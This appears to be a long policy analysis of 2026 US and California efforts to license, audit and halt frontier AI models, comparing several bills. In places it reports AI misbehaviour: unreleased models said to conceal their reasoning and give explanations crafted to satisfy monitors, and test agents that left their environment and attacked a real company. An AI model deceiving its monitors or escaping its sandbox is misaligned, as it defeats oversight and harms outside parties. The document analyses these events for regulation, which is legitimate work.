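Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing officials the models for a month and expected a staggered launch, but did not expect officials to approve each customer.

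OpenAI had tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, could attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its safety framework. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company said it was accepting the limits as the quickest route to a wide release, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

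OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). It was formally voluntary, since OpenAI received a request rather than an order. But the request came two weeks after the government had switched off a competitor's best models because that company refused a similar request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

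Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. It relies on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies may read it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy also affects the companies' own employees, most of whom have no security clearance, as one early reaction to the order points out in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

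### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics from different political camps describe this as licensing. Dean Ball, who wrote with Ramakrishnan about regulating companies instead of models, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become compulsory licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and that this seems to include the administration. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reaches the same conclusion from the left. He concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, but objects that this one acted without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret.

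"Licensing" is a fair but imprecise description of the effect. A normal licence sets out what a company must do and gives it some protection once it has complied. American developers have neither clear requirements nor that protection. Anthropic cooperated with official testers before its launch but lost access to its market three days after launching.

The critics disagree about the remedy. Rozenshtein, Conner and the Atlantic Council want Congress to write a proper process into law. Anthropic agrees, and said on the day of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, takes the opposite view, arguing that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, and that conditions that start with safety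 may extend to what a model is allowed to say.

The events of June support the institute's fear, but they are a weak argument for having no law. The government had no licensing statute, so it used export law to stop the models, which gives companies fewer protections than any licensing statute probably would. Without new legislation, the government can keep using export law this way. A statute would not protect companies completely, since a president who stretches export law could also stretch a licensing law, but it would give judges published criteria for reviewing the decision.

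### Delay and competition

The most obvious drawback of approval is delay. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays so far have been short. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited launch and approval of its broad launch.

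A fixed review period also causes limited delay, because the delay does not accumulate from one model to the next. If every review takes 30 days, each model comes out 30 days late, but the time between releases stays the same. After ten releases the company is 30 days behind schedule, not 300, provided that it keeps working on the next model during each review. Without a deadline, the company cannot count on the delay staying this short. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is hard to build with "a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

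Delay can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the June shutdown hurt the people who use these models to defend computer systems. Giving trusted defenders access first is a good answer, and both companies were already doing some of this, but choosing the defenders is difficult. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, although European hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

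Licensing may also protect established companies from competition. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns of a "competitive moat" that keeps out the next generation of innovators, and prefers standards that emerge from practice. A capability threshold partly answers this objection, because a start-up whose models are well below it needs no review. But a small company that builds a dangerous model would face the same review as Google and have far fewer lawyers to handle it. The government could test such models at public expense, but it would have little reason to exempt them, since a cyberattack that uses a start-up's model is no less harmful.

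Approval can also distort competition among customers. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 while their competitors waited, and early access may be a considerable advantage in a fast-moving business.

### Political favour and industry influence

Anthropic had reason to suspect that the government's motives went beyond safety. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Conner imagines a worse case, in which the government lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and makes the Democrats wait.

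The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence that the administration wasn't acting solely out of hostility toward Anthropic, because it was on better terms with OpenAI. But it still treated the companies differently, making a request of OpenAI before its launch and giving Anthropic an order after its launch. This may be because Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, or because of the feud. The government has published no criteria or reasons, so neither outsiders nor a company trying to avoid similar treatment can tell which.

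Amodei had called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" shortly before the letter arrived. Conner suggests mandatory disclosure of any restriction, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president. He sees two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a system.

Companies can also influence the government. Sacks and others warn that companies may use safety rules to exclude competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone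 can turn them into weapons, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic has also offered government testers staff and computing power.

These criteria are sensible, and officials had nothing comparable in June. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first. But the standard would be written by the companies whose models officials may have to block, and those companies would also supply some of the people and machines to apply it. Aviation regulators depend on manufacturers' expertise in a similar way. A regulator can reduce the conflict of interest by adopting the standard in public, after hearing from people outside the industry, and by paying for its own testers.

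### Expertise and secret tests

Ball's complaint that officials do not know their own requirements is also a complaint about their expertise. The nuclear regulator had much more expertise in 1978 and still missed the warning from Davis-Besse. Licensing makes part of the officials' work easier, because the applicant has to show that a model is safe and they do not have to discover the danger themselves. But if officials can't judge the applicant's evidence, approval may do harm by reassuring people without good reason.

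Good specialists are scarce everywhere. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote the sceptical paper on feasibility with Guha, has since accepted a job as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Even a competent office has to worry about companies training models to pass its tests. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, told Axios that laboratories could try to "game" official benchmarks. Classified tests make this harder, but they also leave developers unsure whether they need a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a reasonable compromise in which the government would keep its detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

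### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Amodei argues that such models are harder to keep safe because the developer can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards. Supporters see an advantage in this, since no single company controls who uses the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls have to apply at the right points, because developers lose control when they publish the weights. The letter that removed Fable 5 in an evening would have had almost no effect on a model that thousands of people had already copied.

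This strengthens the case for approval before release, but also for not relying on it. The White House framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and an American licence does not bind a developer in China. One of the eight models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit was Chinese, and blocking an American model achieves little if a foreign one can already do the same thing.

A review achieves more when the American model is well ahead of the best freely available one. A few months' lead would give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers could download a model able to exploit them. Officials would therefore have to compare the two models for every application to judge whether a review is worthwhile. The first criterion on Anthropic's proposed scale roughly measures this gap.

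### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may restrict what Congress can do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. These might resemble the rules the Supreme Court set for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go promptly before a judge.

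Those rules would fit badly with a strict licensing system, in which the applicant has to prove that a model is safe, but fairly well with a short review followed by a court hearing if the government wants to block the release. The law protects research papers much more clearly than it protects weights. If the government tried to classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear secrets, it would have to stop scientists from publishing, which American courts very rarely allow.

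Due process is a smaller obstacle. The Constitution guarantees fair procedure to someone who loses a right they already have, so a law should specify when a developer acquires a right to train or release a model. Deciding how fast a licensing office may act is harder. Congress could exempt the office from the usual procedures so that it can keep up with the technology, but export control already has such an exemption, and Anthropic's experience on 12 June shows what a company can lose under it. A sensible law might let the office issue a temporary order within hours and require it to give reasons and hold a hearing within days.

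### China's filing system

Registration can turn into approval, as it has in China. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's safety and file details with the authorities. In practice, it cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing. The James Madison Institute says registration has turned into licensing, giving the government a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may output.

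The Chinese system shows that a government can review a large number of models against detailed criteria. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. But many of the forbidden subjects are political, and it is much easier to check whether a model refuses a question than whether it is capable of sabotage. The Chinese system is therefore better evidence for the institute's warning about censorship than for the claim that licensing can prevent a catastrophe. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public.

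### Models that companies do not release

The American review has the same gap. It precedes a planned release, so a company that plans no release has no review to undergo.

The Hugging Face break-in fell outside the scope of the government's release decision. It came about three days after the administration approved GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. That approval covered the public product, not OpenAI's tests of the same model without safeguards. The unreleased model behind most of the attack would never have come up for approval.

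Such models are now important to the companies' work. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release, for programming, long independent tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many experimental models it trains as part of its ordinary research. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

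On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources had warned that AI's power was outgrowing people's ability to control it. Some insiders think the problem is solvable and others want training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources described tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some models had concealed their reasoning or given explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

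OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The sources are anonymous and describe models that outsiders cannot examine, but the Hugging Face break-in had already confirmed Anthropic's remark. Requiring approval at release may make the problem worse. A company that expects a slow or hostile review can keep its best model in-house, use it to build the next one, and avoid the outside testing that would come with a launch.

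Concealed reasoning is a problem for licensing at any stage, because officials would be judging a model partly on evidence it had learned to falsify. Licensing the training run or internal use would at least give a regulator authority over these models, but officials would first have to know that the models exist. At present, the main American requirement to tell a government about the risks of internal use is California's, under which companies must send a quarterly summary of whatever assessments they have chosen to make.

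## Bills that add outside audits and a power to stop a model

Several proposals in Congress and California would let officials learn about unreleased models, and sometimes stop them, without making companies get approval for each one. They add outside evaluators, emergency orders or both to the existing reporting laws. None is law yet, and the bills before Congress expire when its current term ends in early January 2027. Unless Congress passes them within weeks, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

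### A bill that only requires reports

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the simplest of these bills. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan. A developer would have to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity had occurred. If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to inform the party leaders in both houses and the chairs of six committees.

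Developers would have to report:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get access it should not have;
- theft of model weights, including attempts with a credible chance of success;
- abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research in a way that threatens security or public safety;
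- near misses in which only luck, or somebody else's actions, prevented serious harm.

Moran's bill would make a dangerous ability reportable before anyone had used it, whereas SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an injury. Commerce would decide which models to cover, using thresholds based on capability or other measures, so efficient training alone would not exempt a model.

The bill also protects companies that file reports, an approach borrowed from aviation. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Prosecutors could still prove the same facts from other sources. These protections should make companies more candid, but they could undermine the goal of collecting evidence for later rules, because a company that disclosed a danger could argue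 that officials may not use the disclosure to regulate it. Officials could use a report to respond to a threat to public safety, but the bill gives them no power to halt a model, so they would have to find that power in another law.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and gives the larger developers extra duties.

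| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Release reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | The above, plus a published safety framework, registration, a yearly audit and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The above, plus continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation |

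The bill's spending test is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but the bill weakens it by also requiring revenue. A company that spent $5 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would have only the duties in the first row. The bill also keeps the compute threshold, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise but not lower. The Under Secretary would have to consider gains in efficiency when reviewing the threshold, even though such gains are a reason to lower it.

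In other respects the bill fixes much of what critics dislike about SB 53. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a weak one. Developers would have to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report, and penalties of up to $1 million would accumulate daily. Unlike SB 53, though, the bill does not protect whistleblowers.

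The yearly auditor would decide whether a company had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. An independent verification organisation, which would need a federal licence, would decide whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and its work would cover internal use. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The bill does not clearly require the company to follow the recommendations, although the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

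Under the bill, a company is "good enough" to pass if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so the company would pass. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while people who had never used the model would share the risk. Evaluators would also have to estimate the chance of disaster, and they have no reliable way to do so.

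### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of that risk uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage as California's law. An independent verification organisation that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without an alert.

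An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
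3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order that includes written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade it by renaming the model.

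This is a much fairer procedure than Anthropic got in June, when a letter from the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. A company would learn the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. But courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims against the emergency power itself. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, they might never review it. Another 19-day shutdown could therefore end without a judge hearing the company's other objections.

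The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not bar another letter like the one in June if the government gave a different reason, such as a lesser threat to national security.

### A switch at the Department of Homeland Security

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Moran on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model, slow it down or cut off its users. It covers systems whose computing cost more than $100 million and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

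The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the government acts after an incident. A "covered incident" includes a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary did not answer it within five days.

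Officials could therefore step in after a fairly small loss of control, without having to predict a disaster. But the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and companies would have 15 days to report them.

Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC on 6 August, "We need to get this bill across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He said this was because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September he also called for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act.

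### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

Anthropic has circulated an early, private draft of a bill in Congress. The company told Bloomberg that the draft contains the proposals it has promoted since June (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would review them regularly.

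To suspend a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

The government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June without a hearing, so the company has an obvious reason to want a judge involved first. The arrangement would also benefit the public, because a president would find it harder to punish a company for political reasons, and judges can issue temporary orders quickly. But the judge would have to understand technical evidence that the government's own specialists might dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than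 the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### California's November report

California's proposal is the strictest. Its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts. The proposal would restore much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

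CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the main recommendations. The state would set safety standards and license the organisations that test companies against them. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical safety incidents. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could limit the use of AI to design AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use for it.

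State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the order would apply in the meantime.

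In September Newsom laid some of the groundwork by signing SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new commission would write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would cover whether a system complies with California law, and the advanced standards whether it does substantially better than the law requires. Only specially qualified auditors could judge systems against the advanced standards. The November report proposes making independent verification compulsory for frontier developers.

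The legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that Becerra's statement did not mention limits on AI that designs AI, which Wiblin considers the most important part. Wiblin adds that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, or about three months after the end of a special session if they passed it in one.

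| Proposal | What companies must report | Deadline | Who checks | Who can stop a model, and when | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasion of control, weight theft, dangerous abilities, near misses | 7 days | Commerce can demand records | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Weight theft, loss of control, deception, catastrophic harm | 72 hours | Yearly auditor; licensed organisation for the largest firms | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Departmental hearing; court only after a final order |
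| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, concealment, resistance to shutdown, serious harm, all outside testing | 15 days | Homeland Security, after an order | Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | Reconsideration, then an appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents | 72 hours for an evaluator's warning | Registered evaluators | Federal judge, if Commerce shows an imminent risk | A judge decides beforehand |
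| California's report | Critical safety incidents, including harmless losses of control | 48 hours for most | State-licensed evaluators | State officials, if catastrophe is imminent or loss of control is a serious risk | Court, while the order applies |

### The July break-in under each proposal

Suppose the Hugging Face break-in happened again under each of these texts, with nobody hurt and modest damage, and that the developer and its models were large enough to be covered. If the deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, the results would probably be:

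| Proposal | Would the company have to report? | By when? | Could anyone halt the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | 27 July | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | 23 July | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | 4 August, if at all | Probably not |
| Anthropic's draft | It depends on the definition of a major incident | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
| California's report | Yes | 22 July | Possibly, if the company refused to act |

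Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has a narrow exception for behaviour in tests. It applies only if the evaluation is the sole cause of the behaviour and was designed to elicit it, and if the behaviour does not suggest that the model would do something similar in ordinary use. OpenAI could have cited the exception because its test was designed to elicit hacking, but it had told the agents to attack test programs, and they attacked a real company. The bill would separately require a report on the models' hacking abilities.

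The FRONTIER Act doesn't exempt a loss of control during testing from reporting, but it also doesn't define "loss of control", so a company that considered the event a sandbox failure could still argue that it had nothing to report. If OpenAI used less than 10^26 operations to train the models, the bill would not have covered the incident. Commerce could have halted the models only if it found an imminent risk of a disaster far larger than what had happened. An official might have argued that agents able to break into one company could soon do $1 billion in damage elsewhere, but this would have been a bold claim about a test that OpenAI was already shutting down.

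The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover this break-in, even though Lieu promoted it by pointing to hacks like this one. The bill excludes structured tests, and the break-in began in one. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment" and that the agents had left theirs. Even then, OpenAI's internal model might not qualify, because the bill covers companies that make the technology in question available to others and earn revenue from it. Congress could fix both gaps by covering any event that affects somebody outside the test and by dropping the revenue condition for unreleased models.

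California's plan would make any loss of control reportable, even if it hurt nobody. But its shutdown power is for cases where the company fails to act, and OpenAI stopped the test the day it understood what had happened.

None of these powers would have helped between 11 and 13 July, because nobody at OpenAI or in government knew that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. The better opportunity came with the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June. The agents' misuse of the installation service was arguably an attempt to get unauthorised access, so Moran's bill would have required a report by 4 July, a week before the break-in. If the event also counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could have required an immediate outside assessment without claiming that a catastrophe was near. In this case, the power to send in an evaluator would have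 been more useful than the power to halt a model.

### Auditors whom the companies pay

Evaluators are useful only if they are willing to report bad news. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are cautious so that companies will invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" at a state senate hearing, according to CalMatters.

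Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would both forbid tying an auditor's pay to the result. That rule is necessary but fairly weak, because an auditor who writes a harsh report can get the same fee and still not be hired the next year.

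Audits would work better if the company did not choose its auditor. California's report suggests considering a system in which officials assign evaluators. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for government review, which would avoid the commercial conflict altogether. But officials would need the expertise and could face political pressure.

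The FRONTIER Act lets the company choose its independent verification organisation and relies mainly on the threat that the organisation could lose its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives the organisation a strong incentive to report problems. But the bill also protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. Under this provision, however, an evaluator that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing.

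Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raises a different problem. He says companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan replies that strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show. Both could be right, depending on what the evaluator examines. A company can easily satisfy a checklist about its own framework, but would find it harder to satisfy a specialist who decides what to test.

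### Too few evaluators, and what they may see

Wiblin, who supports California's plan, concedes there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues think a proper evaluation requires experts in subjects ranging from cybersecurity to mental health, and should also examine a company's internal incentives.

The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the shortage. The largest developers would not need an independent verification organisation until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on work. These organisations could hire specialists for parts of an assessment. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the market for verification was large and independent enough. Probably fewer than ten companies would meet the size test for this duty, so the system would need only a few very good teams. The yearly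 audit has no such delay and would apply to more companies.

Evaluators also need adequate access. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let evaluators control what they publish. The FRONTIER Act would nearly meet the request for access. The largest developers would have to give the organisation access to their records, systems and staff, and the organisation would have to disclose any important limit on what it saw. For the yearly audit, a company could insist, as in Illinois, that the auditor take no notes.

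Companies can reasonably object to wide access, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights or security records gives a spy someone else to bribe or impersonate. Evaluators could do much of their work on the developer's premises and computers, which would reduce this risk without letting the company decide what they examine. A ban on taking notes is harder to justify when the auditor must produce a detailed report.

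### What the public would learn

The proposals differ widely on what would be made public. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would publish a summary of each outside assessment and a redacted copy within 30 days. If officials thought a company had blacked out too much of an assessment of its safeguards, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. Under Moran's bill, incident reports would stay secret, and the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt non-public information from freedom of information laws.

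Secrecy is sensible for a report that describes how to get around a safeguard, but it also helps a government avoid embarrassment. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final emergency orders but not provisional ones, so the government could switch off a major model for six weeks without officially telling the public. Members of Congress would know and customers would notice, but both might be unable to explain the reason for the shutdown.

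Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. This would be especially valuable in a field with no settled methods. A regulator could delay publishing dangerous details but immediately disclose what the evaluator tested and whether the company refused access to anything.

### Overriding the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on these subjects, although the company has since said it would make the clause more precise.

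The best argument for this is that the federal rules would be stronger than most of what they replaced. All large developers would have to meet minimum standards, and companies would have one set of forms and deadlines. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue companies that broke the reporting rules.

However, for months after enactment, developers might have fewer enforceable duties than they have in California now. The bill doesn't delay the clause that overrides state laws, so it would presumably apply immediately, while Commerce would have 180 days to create a channel for incident reports and companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. Congress could solve this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement began.

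A more lasting objection to the FRONTIER Act is that everything would depend on one department. The three state laws give several governments a chance to notice a danger, whereas a federal administration that opposed AI regulation could leave the minimum standards weak or never issue an emergency order. According to CNA, Anthropic itself argued in June that states should keep all their power to pass such laws unless Congress enacts a strong one. The FRONTIER Act's provisions are strong, but the officials who would have to enforce them currently work for a president who has rejected calls to slow AI down.

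California might keep part of its plan under the FRONTIER Act, because the three subjects the Act reserves for the federal government do not include emergency shutdowns or limits on AI that designs AI. A court could still decide that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal system. The Act would almost certainly override California's requirements for 48-hour reports and compulsory evaluators.

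Congress is not close to preempting state AI laws. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after their victory in November. They could pass a bill with the support of a few Republican senators, but overriding a presidential veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and kill switches might attract such majorities. A bill that preempted stricter state laws probably would not attract them.

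### Whether an "imminent" danger comes too late

People who want stronger rules worry that officials would have to wait until it was almost too late to stop a model. An AI that helps design a more dangerous successor may not put anyone in immediate danger. By the time more than 50 people are in immediate danger, somebody may have stolen the weights, or the model may have copied itself elsewhere. As Baker Botts notes, none of the incidents that companies have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage.

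The FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk may be broader than it looks. The Act defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A Secretary could use this reading to act early, but a court might reject it because the word "imminent" would then add very little.

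Companies have good reasons to want a high threshold. A vague trigger would make it easier for officials to repeat June's shutdown on unpublished evidence, or to threaten companies they disliked.

These concerns apply most strongly to a long, complete shutdown, and are much weaker for a 48-hour halt to one test or an order to keep a model off the internet until an evaluator has examined it. A law could let officials take those milder steps when they had credible evidence that a company had lost control, and reserve the "imminent" standard for longer shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated responses and California's rule about the least restrictive measure take a similar approach.

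Under California's proposed limits on AI that designs AI, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they give to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable, without having to identify a particular model that was about to cause a disaster. But officials would need a way to check how companies were using their computers.

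## Limits on computing power

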